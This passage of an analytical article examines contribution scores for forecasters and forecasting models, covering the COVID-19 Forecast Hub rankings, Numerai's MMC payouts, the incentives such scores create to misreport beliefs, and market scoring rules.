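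The last method probably did best because each removal changes the remaining forecasters' leave-one-out scores, but the contribution-weighted model drops about half the crowd at once without recomputing them.

### Dropping people and weighting the rest

Most of the model's gain comes from dropping people. An equally weighted mean of the positive contributors achieved 60 percent of the full model's improvement over the plain mean on Forecasting ACE, and 79 percent for European inflation. A small group was enough to achieve the gain. For inflation, an equally weighted mean of the six best contributors scored 62.57, compared with 60.97 for the full model, although Budescu and Chen arrived at the number six only after seeing the results. With fewer than three people, the forecast was worse than the plain mean of everyone.

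In *The Wisdom of a Kalman Crowd*, Nash (2019) separated selection from weighting in forecasts of 12 US economic variables. He kept the people the model had selected but weighted them by a measure inversely related to their past squared errors instead of by contribution. This beat the original model on average at all five forecast horizons. Contribution was useful for choosing the group, but standalone accuracy was a better guide to each member's weight.

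Selection helps most when some members are much better than others. In their earlier version, Budescu and Chen tested this with predictions of American football games. They replaced a third of the fans with simulated experts, whose predicted point differences were never more than 15 points off. The model closed 15 percent of the gap to 100 in these mixed groups and 4 percent in all-expert groups. In groups of ordinary fans, it did slightly worse than the plain mean.

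### How stable contribution is, and how long a record it needs

Many of the European inflation forecasters had fairly stable contributions. About 31 percent had positive scores in more than 80 percent of the quarters, and 36 percent had them in fewer than 20 percent. The remaining third moved in and out of the selected group. Contributions were much less stable across subjects, and 41 percent of forecasters helped the crowd on either inflation or GDP growth but hurt it on the other. Since the crowd showed no skill at forecasting GDP growth, many of those contributions may have been luck.

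Standalone accuracy also persists. Karvetski and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.70 between people's accuracy in one season and the next. Their measure also gives credit for answering more questions, so part of the correlation may reflect steady participation.

The Forecasting ACE minimum of ten resolved questions is a short record. A forecaster who is right 60 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of getting five or fewer of ten questions right. Chen and colleagues tried longer records with the trained individuals from 2013–14. With 25 practice questions, the 20 best contributors scored 95.29 on 36 other questions, closing 27 percent of the gap left by standalone weights. In the football test, the model had identified all the simulated experts by the third week, after more than 40 games, but their artificial accuracy made them unusually easy to spot. A few dozen questions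 may be enough when differences in skill are large.

Shorter records can work better than longer ones, because people and conditions change. Olsson and Loveday got better results from the latest quarter than from longer histories. However, such a short record made the contribution weights erratic, and equal weights for the same people were safer. With the full history of European inflation forecasts, contribution weights cut the crowd's error by 27 percent, compared with 12 percent for equal weights.

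### The plain average as a rival

A plain average often beats more complicated weighted combinations, as *Forecasting* notes. Olsson and Loveday cite earlier work on the European survey in which the plain average beat many alternatives for GDP growth and unemployment, though not for inflation. Budescu and Chen's results fit this pattern, since their model had a significant advantage only for inflation.

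The main problem is that an organiser has to estimate the weights from limited data. Nash calculated that, with only two past results for each forecaster, equal weights do slightly better when forecasters have similar skill, while estimated weights do much better when one forecaster is highly reliable and the other is not. In his US data, contribution weights did better than equal weights on average, especially at longer horizons, but worse for some variables at short ones. For the GDP price index one quarter ahead, the typical error was 0.43 percentage points with contribution weights and 0.40 with equal weights.

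Gaps in forecasters' records add further uncertainty. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), weighting human forecasters by past performance made their combined forecasts of US epidemic deaths better or worse, depending on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts.

The choice of average matters too. Karvetski and colleagues found that the median generally beat the mean on Good Judgment Project questions, and that fewer ways of selecting forecasters improved on the median than on the mean. Budescu and Chen measured their model's gains against the mean, so an organiser who already uses the median would probably see a smaller improvement.

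## Ranking models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Researchers have also applied contribution scores to computer models that forecast epidemics, using data from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a research lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the hub in April 2020. By May 2022 it had collected forecasts from over 90 teams and 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Every week the hub combined the latest forecasts into one ensemble, which the CDC used in its official communications.

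For weekly deaths, each team submitted 23 quantiles per forecast. A 0.9 quantile of 200, for example, means the team sees a 90 percent chance of at most 200 deaths. The hub combined the teams' numbers one quantile at a time, so the ensemble's 0.9 quantile was the mean or median of all the teams' 0.9 quantiles.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models, including the ensemble and a simple baseline that projected the latest weekly count forward. The ensemble's error was 39 percent below the baseline's, and no single model did better overall. Yet the ensemble gave the best forecast for a given state and week less often than any other model. Because the CDC relied on the ensemble, a team's usefulness depended on how its model changed the ensemble.

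### The weighted interval score

The hub's forecasts need a score that works with quantiles. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the one the hub uses, the weighted interval score. The 23 quantiles give a median and 11 intervals, which should contain the outcome between 10 and 98 percent of the time. For an interval that should contain it with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

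width + (2/α) × distance from the outcome to the interval

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. Cramer and colleagues give the example of a 50 percent interval from 40 to 60 deaths when 30 people die. The width is 20, the outcome misses the interval by 10, and 2/α is 4, so the score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60.

The weighted interval score multiplies each of the 11 interval scores by α/2, adds half the absolute error of the median, and divides the total by 11.5. The score is proper and measured in deaths, and lower is better. A team that put every quantile at the same number would get its absolute error as its score.

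The penalty on each quantile grows linearly with its distance from the outcome, so the mean of several forecasts never scores worse than the forecasts do on average. It scores better only when some of their quantiles at the same level fall on opposite sides of the outcome. If every team's quantile at some level is too low, averaging gains nothing at that level, so a model whose quantile is too high can be valuable.

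### Two measures of importance

In *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, Kim and colleagues use two methods to measure what each model adds to an ensemble. The method they call "leave one model out" is the leave-one-out score, and the one they call "leave all subsets of models out" is the Shapley value without the empty group.

With ten models, a model's all-subsets score is the unweighted average of its mean contributions to groups of each size, from one other model to all nine.

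Because the all-subsets scores skip the empty group, their total for n models is n/(n − 1) times the amount by which the full ensemble beats its average member. They therefore divide the gain from combining the models, while ordinary Shapley values divide the ensemble's whole improvement over having no forecast.

### What the leave-one-out score rewards

For point forecasts, squared error and a plain mean, Kim and colleagues break the leave-one-out score into parts. If eᵢ is model i's error and j and k stand for other models, the score is

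φᵢ = −eᵢ²/n² − (2/n²) × sum of eᵢeⱼ + (2n − 1)/[n(n − 1)]² × (sum of eⱼ² + 2 × sum of eⱼeₖ)

where the last sum counts each pair of other models once. Each part has a plain meaning:

- eᵢ² is the model's own squared error, which lowers its score.
- eᵢeⱼ is negative when the model errs in the opposite direction to another model, which raises its score. Erring in the same direction lowers it.
- eⱼ² is another model's squared error. The less accurate the others are, the more room there is to improve on them.
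- eⱼeₖ is large when two of the other models make the same mistake. Their errors then do not cancel, so a different model has more to add.

The formula becomes simpler if E stands for the mean error of all the other models:

φᵢ = (E − eᵢ) × ((2n − 1)E + eᵢ)/n²

This is positive whenever eᵢ lies between E and −(2n − 1)E, a wide range. Suppose eight models' forecasts are on average 20 deaths too low. A ninth model improves the ensemble if its forecast is between 20 too low and 340 too high. It helps most at 160 too high, which brings the mean exactly to the outcome.

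### Massachusetts in December 2021

A real forecast for Massachusetts followed this pattern. Kim and colleagues studied nine models that had forecast the state's deaths four weeks ahead in every week of 2021. On 27 November, the models forecast deaths for the week ending 25 December. Karlen-pypm had a weighted interval score of 20.4. UMass-MechBayes scored 38.5, with a very wide 95 percent interval that reached 1,110 deaths. CovidAnalytics-DELPHI scored 123.4, with a narrow range that was far too high.

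DELPHI was the least accurate of the nine models, but it had the highest leave-one-out score. It was the only one whose central estimate was too high. Without it, the ensemble's central estimate would have dropped below 150 deaths and moved further from the outcome. Karlen-pypm's error was a sixth of DELPHI's, but its forecast resembled several others, so removing it would have made less difference to the ensemble's accuracy.

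A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. If eight models each forecast 20 deaths too few and the ninth forecasts 120 too many, the mean is only 4.4 too low. If the ninth is exactly right instead, the mean is 17.8 too low, so the perfect forecast contributes less to the mean's accuracy than the very bad one.

Weeks like this were exceptions. Over all of 2021, models that forecast more accurately for Massachusetts tended to have higher leave-one-out scores.

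### Skill or luck

DELPHI may have foreseen something that the other models missed, or it may just have tended to forecast too many deaths. Its score for that week would be the same either way. A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how much credit a constant bias can earn. Three forecasters predict a quantity that varies around zero. Forecaster 1 always says −1, forecaster 2 always says −0.5, and forecaster 3 always says b, which the researchers varied from −1 to 3. Their formula gives these leave-one-out scores:

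| Forecaster 3 always says | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Forecaster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.19 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |

Forecaster 3 is most accurate when b is 0 but contributes most when b is 1.5, where it cancels the bias of the other two. When b is 3, its forecast is badly wrong, but it scores 0.31, the same as when b is 0. Forecaster 1 becomes the top contributor once b passes 2, because it then helps offset forecaster 3. Its score rises from −0.19 to 1.31 although its forecast never changes. Kim and colleagues found the same general pattern when the forecasters gave full probability distributions and the weighted interval score replaced squared error.

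A longer record can distinguish a constant bias from skill, as long as the other forecasters do not always err in the same direction. Suppose forecasters 1 and 2 sometimes forecast 1 and 0.5 instead. In those periods, a constant forecast of 1.5 scores −0.44, while a forecast of 0 still scores 0.31. The biased forecaster scores higher over the whole record only if the others forecast too low more than three quarters of the time.

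Cramer and colleagues found that the COVID-19 models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. A model that was always too high would have helped the ensemble during the rises and hurt it during the falls. Up to October 2021, DELPHI's error was only 1 percent below the baseline's after adjustment for the difficulty of its forecasts, and one good contribution two months later is weak evidence of skill.

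A model that makes a correct and unusual forecast may not stay accurate. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) report in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that in July 2021 Karlen-pypm was the only model in the hub to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave. It had by far the best score at the time, but it kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and within weeks it had the worst score. Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only at turning points, because that favours models that regularly predict dramatic changes. For the same reason, contribution scores should include the weeks when an unusual forecast was wrong.

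If a group's bias is persistent, the organiser can also correct it directly. In the simulation, adding 0.75 to the mean of forecasters 1 and 2 would remove their bias without forecaster 3. A forecaster whose only merit was a constant opposite bias would then add nothing. Measuring contributions to a bias-corrected ensemble would be a stricter test than that of Kim and colleagues, who used the uncorrected mean.

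Forecasters can earn credit for too much or too little confidence in the same way. In another simulation, three forecasters all centre their forecasts correctly on an outcome with a standard deviation of 1. Two are overconfident, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7. The ensemble's standard deviation is the average of the three, so a third forecaster with the correct value of 1 would bring it only to 0.73, while a value of 1.8 would bring it to 1. The third forecaster had the highest leave-one-out score when its standard deviation was between 0.7 and about 2.4, even though any value above 1 was too cautious. Above about 2.4, the most overconfident forecaster had the highest score.

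### Ten models over 109 weeks

Kim and colleagues also ranked ten models on a much larger set of forecasts, which covered deaths in all 50 states, one to four weeks ahead, for 109 weeks from November 2020 to November 2022. Each model had submitted over 90 percent of the 21,800 possible forecasts. When a model did not submit a forecast, the researchers gave it the worst score that any model received on that forecast.

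| Model | Weighted interval score | All-subsets score | Leave-one-out score | Forecasts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 2.81 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 3.11 | 0.92 | 93.6% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 42.8 | 1.87 | 0.17 | 95.1% |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | 1.06 | −0.21 | 94.5% |
| CU-select | 47.3 | 1.64 | 0.24 | 96.3% |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 49.8 | 0.94 | −0.09 | 91.7% |
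| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 1.23 | 0.21 | 95.9% |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 52.1 | 0.10 | −0.62 | 100% |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 52.6 | −0.13 | −0.70 | 94.5% |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.94 | −1.00 | 91.7% |

More accurate models generally contributed more. The rank correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for the all-subsets score and 0.83 for the leave-one-out score, a much closer relation than Feng and colleagues found among language models. The accuracy ranking alone would have been enough to pick out the best and worst contributors in the Hub, but not to rank those in the middle correctly.

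BPagano-RtDriven had the lowest error and Karlen-pypm the second lowest, but their order was reversed on both contribution scores. Further down the ranking, USC-SI_kJalpha was less accurate than MOBS-GLEAM_COVID but had higher contribution scores on both measures. Its leave-one-out score was 0.21, compared with −0.21 for MOBS-GLEAM_COVID, so the less accurate model contributed more to the full ensemble.

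Five of the ten models had negative leave-one-out scores, but only two had negative all-subsets scores. A new model can improve a small group more than one that already contains nine others. Suppose nine models each have a mean squared error of 1, and the product of any two models' errors averages 0.6. A tenth model has a mean squared error of 1.6, and the product of its error and any other model's also averages 0.6. Adding it to just one of the others lowers the group's mean squared error from 1 to 0.95, but adding it to all nine raises the error slightly, from 0.644 to 0.646. The tenth model would have a negative leave-one-out score but could still have a positive all-subsets score.

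Other hub data also show these diminishing returns. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, formed every possible group from the models in several US hubs. For influenza admissions, going from four models to seven improved average accuracy by only 2 percent, but the spread in accuracy among groups of the same size, measured by the interquartile range, fell by 56.5 percent. Adding a model can therefore make accuracy depend less on which models the organiser chose, a benefit that the model's average leave-one-out score does not measure.

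The all-subsets score is more relevant than the leave-one-out score if teams may drop out, but it is less stable because results in small groups vary a lot. In the Massachusetts data, the variance of the nine leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.03 in the calmest week to 387 in the most extreme. In that extreme week, some models' contributions depended heavily on the size of the group they joined. Since the scores are in deaths, a few such weeks can dominate a model's average.

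### Missing forecasts

Karlen-pypm and BPagano-RtDriven swap places at the top of the table because of the penalty for missing forecasts. Karlen-pypm missed 6.4 percent of its forecasts, while BPagano-RtDriven missed none. When Kim and colleagues left out the missing forecasts instead, Karlen-pypm's error fell to 33.1, compared with 40.2 for BPagano-RtDriven. When they filled the gaps with the average score of the other models, Karlen-pypm's error was 35.5. Under either method, Karlen-pypm led on accuracy and on both contribution scores. Cramer and colleagues, who adjusted for the difficulty of each model's forecasts, also found it more accurate over an earlier period, with an error 36 percent below the baseline's, compared with 23 percent for BPagano-RtDriven. Karlen-pypm was therefore probably the most accurate of the ten models as well as the best contributor.

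The penalty also accounts for some of the negative scores. With a plain mean and the weighted interval score, the leave-one-out scores for any one forecast cannot add up to less than zero, because the full ensemble is the average of all the ensembles with one model missing. The leave-one-out scores in the table add up to −0.37, which only the penalties can explain. When missing forecasts are left out, three models have negative leave-one-out scores and one has a negative all-subsets score.

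Some differences between the accuracy and contribution rankings remain. USC-SI_kJalpha still has a higher leave-one-out score than MOBS-GLEAM_COVID (0.41 versus 0.10), but a slightly lower all-subsets score. PSI-DRAFT remains by far the least accurate model, but the baseline now has the lowest leave-one-out score.

No simple rule for missing forecasts is entirely fair. Leaving them out lets a team skip weeks when it expects to do badly, but penalising them can also have odd effects. Kim and colleagues give an example with three influenza models in the paper on their software, *modelimportance*. They deleted one forecast each from two of the models, PSI-DICE and MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH. When they left the gaps out of the averages, PSI-DICE had the highest average leave-one-out score, 37.2. Filling each gap with the worst score for that forecast lowered PSI-DICE's average to −17.6, because its missing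 forecast was one with very large errors. The same penalty raised MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH's average from −75.0 to −61.1, because even the worst score on its missing forecast was better than its usual score.

To measure accuracy, the hub's researchers compare each pair of models only on the forecasts that both made. Contribution scores are harder to adjust for missing forecasts, because a missing model also changes the group in which the others are scored.

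### The ensemble the CDC used

Kim and colleagues computed all these scores for an equally weighted mean. The hub switched from that mean to the median in July 2020 because one team's extreme forecast occasionally made the mean fail badly. In November 2021, it began giving models with good recent records more weight in its death forecasts. The scores therefore measure what each model would have added to a simpler ensemble than the one the CDC used for most of the period.

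The choice between mean and median matters most for models like DELPHI. Suppose eight models have errors of −35, −30, −25, −22, −18, −15, −10 and −5, and a ninth is 120 too high. Adding the ninth moves the mean error from −20 to −4.4, but the median error only from −20 to −18. A forecast 1,000 too high would move the median by the same amount. The median also gives a lone outlying forecast little influence when that forecast is right.

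The R package modelimportance lets organisers repeat the analysis with their own rule for combining forecasts. Its manual, *Measuring Contributions of Component Models to Ensemble Forecast Accuracy* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026), describes version 0.1.0, released in July 2026. Users can combine forecasts with a mean, a median, a function of their own or a linear pool, which averages the models' probabilities instead of their quantiles. The package reads the standard data format of the hubverse, a set of shared tools for forecasting hubs. There were 31 of these hubs in March 2026, including some for training.

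Two of the package's default settings differ from those used for the published COVID-19 ranking. The package leaves out missing forecasts instead of penalising them. If the user requests all-subsets scores, it weights every coalition equally, as the Banzhaf value does, unless the user selects Shapley-style weights. Two hubs could therefore publish quite different all-subsets scores from the same forecasts, so each should state its settings.

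### Choosing models for the next ensemble

An organiser choosing models needs to know whether past contributions predict future ones. Fox and colleagues tested a related method. For each group size, they took the group of models whose combined forecasts had been most accurate in the past and compared its later forecasts with those of a group of the best individual models. Choosing by the group's record was better for 89.8 percent of sizes and improved accuracy by 6.1 percent on average. The ensembles used the median on all but one older influenza dataset, so the advantage of judging models together does not depend on the plain mean.

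Selecting models by their own recent accuracy did little to improve ensemble forecasts in Europe. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance of combined COVID-19 forecasts*, using a year of data from five countries in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. They repeatedly picked the three to ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. These ensembles were on average about as accurate as the median of all the models. Groups that mixed different types of model did no better than groups of a single type, and groups whose forecasts were further apart had no clear advantage.

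Ray and colleagues found that weighting models by recent accuracy beat the plain median for US deaths in nearly every week. For cases, it did worse than the plain median in the later evaluation because it gave models such as Karlen-pypm more weight just as their performance dropped. Contribution scores based on a few recent weeks could have the same problem. None of these three studies selected models by leave-one-out or all-subsets scores, so the closest evidence for doing so comes from Fox and colleagues, who judged whole groups.

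## Paying for contribution at Numerai, and what it does to honest reporting

Kim and colleagues calculated contribution scores after the COVID-19 teams had submitted their forecasts, so no team could change a forecast to raise its score. Numerai, a hedge fund, pays people partly by contribution, which gives them a reason to adjust their predictions to raise their scores.

Participants train machine-learning models on Numerai's data and submit predictions of how stocks will perform relative to one another. They can back a submission with a stake in NMR, Numerai's cryptocurrency. Numerai averages the submissions, weighted by stake, into a "meta-model" and trades on it. According to Numerai's *Staking*, a model earns more NMR if its score is positive and loses part of its stake, which Numerai destroys, if its score is negative. Numerai also scores unstaked submissions but gives them no weight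 in the meta-model.

A model's stake sets both its weight in the aggregate and how much its owner can win or lose. If participants leave their winnings staked, successful models gain weight over time.

### Meta Model Contribution

Numerai's main contribution score is Meta Model Contribution, or MMC. Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* gives the calculation:

1. Rank the predictions in the submission and convert the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Do the same for the meta-model.
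2. Multiply the meta-model by its correlation with the submission, and subtract the result from the submission. The remainder is uncorrelated with the meta-model.
3. Take the remainder's covariance with the target, which is the measure of later stock returns that participants are trying to predict.

If p is the normalised submission, m the normalised meta-model and y the target, the result is

MMC = cov(p, y) − corr(p, m) × cov(m, y)

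Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1, so that these covariances are also correlations, and the meta-model's correlation with the target is 0.03. A model with a correlation of 0.03 with the target and 0.9 with the meta-model has an MMC of 0.03 − 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.003. A weaker model, with a correlation of 0.02 with the target and 0.3 with the meta-model, has an MMC of 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.011, almost four times as high. A submission identical to the meta-model has an MMC of zero.

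In its announcement of the current version of MMC, Numerai quotes its founder, Richard Craib, asking how much the meta-model's correlation with the target would change if a model's stake increased by a small amount. MMC is proportional to that rate of change. A leave-one-out score instead measures the effect of removing the whole stake. Numerai's original MMC was such a score, but *MMC(2)* replaced it with the subtraction method in 2020.

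### True Contribution

Before Numerai trades on the meta-model's predictions, an optimiser turns them into a portfolio that stays within risk limits. Some of what a model predicts never reaches the portfolio. In 2022 Numerai introduced True Contribution to measure a model's effect on the portfolio's returns.

Numerai first tried scoring each participant by leaving them out and rerunning the optimiser. Identical predictions then got different scores if their stakes differed, and unstaked models always scored zero. The final version uses a gradient, the rate at which the portfolio's return changes as each stake changes. Numerai calculates it for all participants at once by differentiating through the optimiser. It repeats this 100 times, randomly ignoring half the stakes each time, and averages the results.

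True Contribution is closer to the fund's goal because it counts returns after the optimiser has run. But participants could not calculate it themselves, and it depended on optimiser settings that differed between Numerai's two funds and changed from time to time, as Numerai's *Changing scoring payouts again to MMC only* explains. Numerai also found True Contribution much less stable than MMC.

### Changes in the payout rule

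The table shows the main changes to the payout rule. CORR, a model's standalone score, is the correlation between its predictions and the target, with extra weight on the most extreme predictions. TC stands for True Contribution.

| Starting date | Score that determines the payout |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2020 | CORR, or 2 × MMC if the participant chose it |
| 9 April 2022 | 0 or 1 × CORR, plus 0, 1 or 2 × TC |
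| 2 January 2024 | 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC |
| 1 January 2026 | 0.75 × CORR + 2.25 × MMC |
| 28 August 2026 | 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC |
| 6 November 2026 | 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC |

When MMC payouts began, Numerai's *MMC Payouts and Other Tweaks* compared what participants would have earned under each score. Of the top 100 on the main leaderboard, 84 would have earned more from MMC, but only 37 of those ranked 200 to 300 would have. Standalone skill and contribution went together at the top, though the choice of score would still have affected many participants' earnings.

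When payment for contribution was optional, many people with large stakes chose to be paid on CORR alone and made money even though their models had persistently negative True Contribution. The average return on stakes was 30.65 percent over a year in which the fund did poorly. In 2023 Numerai therefore proposed to pay everyone on MMC alone, and said it hoped weaker participants would stop staking.

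Numerai settled on a compulsory mix of CORR and MMC, starting in January 2024. Numerai said it replaced True Contribution with MMC because MMC was more stable, participants could calculate it themselves, and the fund's performance had been most stable when it paid for MMC. The last reason is weak evidence because market conditions also changed between the periods being compared.

Numerai (2026) raised both multipliers in January 2026. The August rule lengthened the scoring period from 20 trading days to 60 and changed how staking works, so its much larger multipliers are not comparable with the earlier ones.

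The current rule uses NCORR and NMMC, which Numerai's *Scoring* defines as correlation and meta-model contribution after Numerai removes a set of known influences from the predictions. A participant's return is 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC, capped at a gain of 200 percent of the stake and a loss of 100 percent. If the two models in the earlier example kept their values under these scores, the more accurate one would earn 34 percent of its stake and the less accurate one 51 percent. For rounds from 14 November, the rule also reduces gains for models whose predictions change a lot between submissions.

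### How much more of a model the group wants

A model can be important to the group and still have an MMC of zero. Suppose two models each have a correlation of 0.02 with the target, are uncorrelated with each other and have equal stakes. The meta-model's correlation with the target is 0.028, and removing either model would reduce it to 0.02. But both models have an MMC of zero because their stakes are already in the best proportion, so slightly increasing either one would not raise the correlation. If one stake were three times the other, the model with the larger stake would have an MMC of −0.004 and the other would have an MMC of 0.012.

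Participants raised this problem in Numerai's forum thread about the new rule, *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*. They objected that MMC measures how much more of a model the fund wants, while they expected payment for what the model had already contributed. One pointed out that if the meta-model predicted the target perfectly, every model would have an MMC of zero. The CORR part of the payout rewards what models already supply, but some participants thought its multiplier of 0.5 was too low for the risk they took.

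The algebra supports their objection. If the meta-model is a stake-weighted average of the submissions, the stake-weighted average of their MMCs is zero, because subtracting the meta-model from itself leaves nothing. This is only approximate in practice, because Numerai also converts the meta-model to ranks. So some participants' gains from MMC roughly equal others' losses, and participants as a group earn a return mainly through CORR. Under the MMC-only proposal, the group would have roughly broken even.

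Numerai replied that a model with a positive CORR and an MMC of zero adds nothing that Numerai and the other participants don't already know. It also said that leaving each model out of the meta-model before scoring it would make almost no difference, because most stakes are very small. The difference is indeed small when many models overlap. If 1,000 models have equal stakes and equal accuracy, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, each model's MMC against the other 999 would be only 0.1 percent of its own correlation with the target. The models could still be valuable together, just as two copies of an advisor can be valuable even though each has a leave-one-out score near zero.

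Another participant suggested that Numerai had already bought the meta-model with its past payouts. The reply was that Numerai has to rebuild the meta-model from new submissions every round. MMC is the right measure for a fund deciding where to add weight, but a poor measure of what the fund owes the people who supplied the current forecast.

### Why a member who believes 60 percent would report 100

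Paying for contribution can also reward members for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose five people forecast a yes-or-no event and the group takes the mean. Four say 50 percent. The fifth believes 60 percent and gets paid by her leave-one-out score, using squared error. If she reports r, the group's forecast is

m = (4 × 0.5 + r)/5

By her own belief, the group's expected squared error is

(m − 0.6)² + 0.24

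She cannot affect the 0.24, but she can make the first part zero by bringing m to 0.6, which requires r = 5 × 0.6 − 2 = 1. Her leave-one-out score is the group's improvement over the 50 percent forecast it would make without her, and her report doesn't change that forecast. She therefore maximises her expected payment by reporting 100 percent.

| Her report | Group's forecast | Group's expected error | Her expected contribution | Her own expected error |
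|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.2464 | 0.0036 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.40 |

Exaggerating nearly triples her contribution, but it makes her own forecast much less accurate than a forecast of 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25. Anyone who read her report alone would think she was certain. Squared error is still a proper scoring rule, but here it scores the group's forecast, so she has a reason to make that forecast match her belief. Since the mean gives her only a fifth of the weight, she has to overstate her disagreement fivefold to do so.

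In a group of n people, someone who believes the probability is q when the others average c does best by reporting q + (n − 1)(q − c), or the nearest possible probability. The exaggeration grows with the size of the group. If 99 others average 50 percent, the best report is 100 percent for anyone whose belief is above 50.5 percent and 0 for anyone whose belief is below 49.5 percent. The organiser would learn whether each person's belief was above or below the others' average, but almost nothing about how confident they were.

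Her exaggeration helps the group if her belief is sound and no one else exaggerates. If two of the five believe 60 percent and both report 100, the mean is 70 percent, and the expected error is 0.25, the same as if everyone had said 50. With three such members, the mean is 80 percent and the error rises to 0.28. Members who anticipated one another's exaggeration would exaggerate less, but they would have to guess by how much.

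Shapley values reduce the problem but don't remove it. They also count what the fifth member adds to smaller groups, where a report of 100 percent would pull the mean too far. In the same example, her best report is about 66 percent under the Shapley value and 71 percent under the Banzhaf value.

Changing the aggregation rule can remove the incentive to exaggerate. If the group has an odd number of members and takes the median of their reports, she can do no better than report her belief, because an exaggerated report either leaves the median where it was or moves it past the point she thinks is right. But in this example the median stays at 50 percent whatever she reports, so her information has no effect.

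Numerai's ranking step also prevents simple exaggeration, since every normalised submission has the same spread. But the payout can still reward a submission that differs from a participant's honest prediction. Suppose her honest prediction is h, and its correlation with the meta-model m is 0.9. If NCORR and NMMC are treated as simple covariances with a target whose standard deviation is 1, the best submission under the current multipliers is proportional to

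h − 0.8 × 0.9 × m

Before submitting her prediction, she subtracts most of what the meta-model already predicts. She has to estimate the meta-model to do this, which is easier because Numerai has released its past signal. The subtraction raises her expected payout by 34 percent, but her submission's correlation with her honest prediction is only 0.75. The fund may be happy with this, because it gets more of what the meta-model lacks, but anyone who traded on her submission alone would be using a worse forecast than she could have provided.

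### Market scoring rules

A group can pay for improvements without encouraging exaggeration if each new report replaces the group's forecast instead of entering an average. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in a market scoring rule, which Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes. The market always shows a current forecast, and anyone can change it. When the outcome is known, each person receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. With squared error, the payment is

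(old forecast − y)² − (new forecast − y)²

If the market is at 50 percent and the fifth member believes the probability is 60 percent, she expects to earn 0.01 by moving the market to 60 and to lose 0.15 by moving it to 100. She cannot change the old forecast, so she maximises her expected payment by maximising the expected score of her own report. Under a proper scoring rule, she does that by reporting honestly, provided she reports only once and cares only about her expected payment.

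She could earn the same 0.01 from the averaging group only by claiming to be certain. Each payment is a marginal contribution, measured in the order people actually reported, whereas the Shapley value averages over every order. Repeating the current forecast earns nothing. If two people have the same information, the first to report gets all the credit, so the rule rewards speed as well as knowledge.

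In effect, each person also pays off the one before, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the first forecast and the last, however many people take part. For a yes-or-no event that starts at 50 percent, that difference is never more than 0.25 in squared error.

Honesty is less certain when people can report more than once. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 60 percent chance of happening, but first moves the market's forecast from 50 percent to 30. Others take this as evidence and move it to 20, and she then moves it to 60. She expects to lose 0.08 on the first trade and gain 0.16 on the second, for a total of 0.08 instead of the 0.01 from one honest report. Her extra gain comes from the people she misled. A trader with an outside interest in the forecast may also be willing to lose money to move it.

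A market scoring rule requires members to report in turn and see the current forecast. Numerai instead combines many people's submissions for the same round, so an average suits it better.

### Incentives on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms that score individuals also have incentive problems. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined Good Judgment Open, Metaculus and CSET-Foretell. They proved that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule, though based on the Brier score, was not proper in practice. In some situations, forecasters could expect a better score by reporting a much higher probability than they believed.

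Several of their criticisms concern the relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster's error with the errors of others on the same question. This adjusts for difficulty, but it can reward people for choosing which questions to answer. If the crowd gives an event a 5 percent chance and a good forecaster knows it will not happen, she can improve on the crowd's squared error by only 0.0025. Her average improvement is usually much larger, so answering would worsen her average even though her answer was perfect. Adding up the scores instead of averaging them removes this problem.

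Adding up individual accuracy scores gives forecasters a reason to copy the crowd on every question, as Sempere and Lawsen also showed. A person who knows nothing can submit the mean forecast and beat the average member by the diversity term. If many people do this and rarely update, the crowd's forecast responds more slowly to news. Paying for contribution removes this incentive, because submitting the mean of the others' forecasts earns a leave-one-out score of zero.

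Contribution scores do not solve the problem of secrecy. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of Metaculus' top ten forecasters left comments on 21 percent or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising it was better not to share. Contribution scores create the same incentive, because once everyone else has a member's information, that member no longer improves the group's judgment by using it. Under a market scoring rule, a trader can share her reasons after she has traded, because later reports do not affect her payment.

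Prizes for the top few forecasters also distort reporting. Sempere (2020) points out in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* that finishing among the winners is a different goal from being accurate. A forecaster who is unlikely to win with honest forecasts may have a better chance with extreme ones that occasionally turn out right. A prize for the highest contribution score creates the same incentive.

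### Stakes, puppet accounts and collusion

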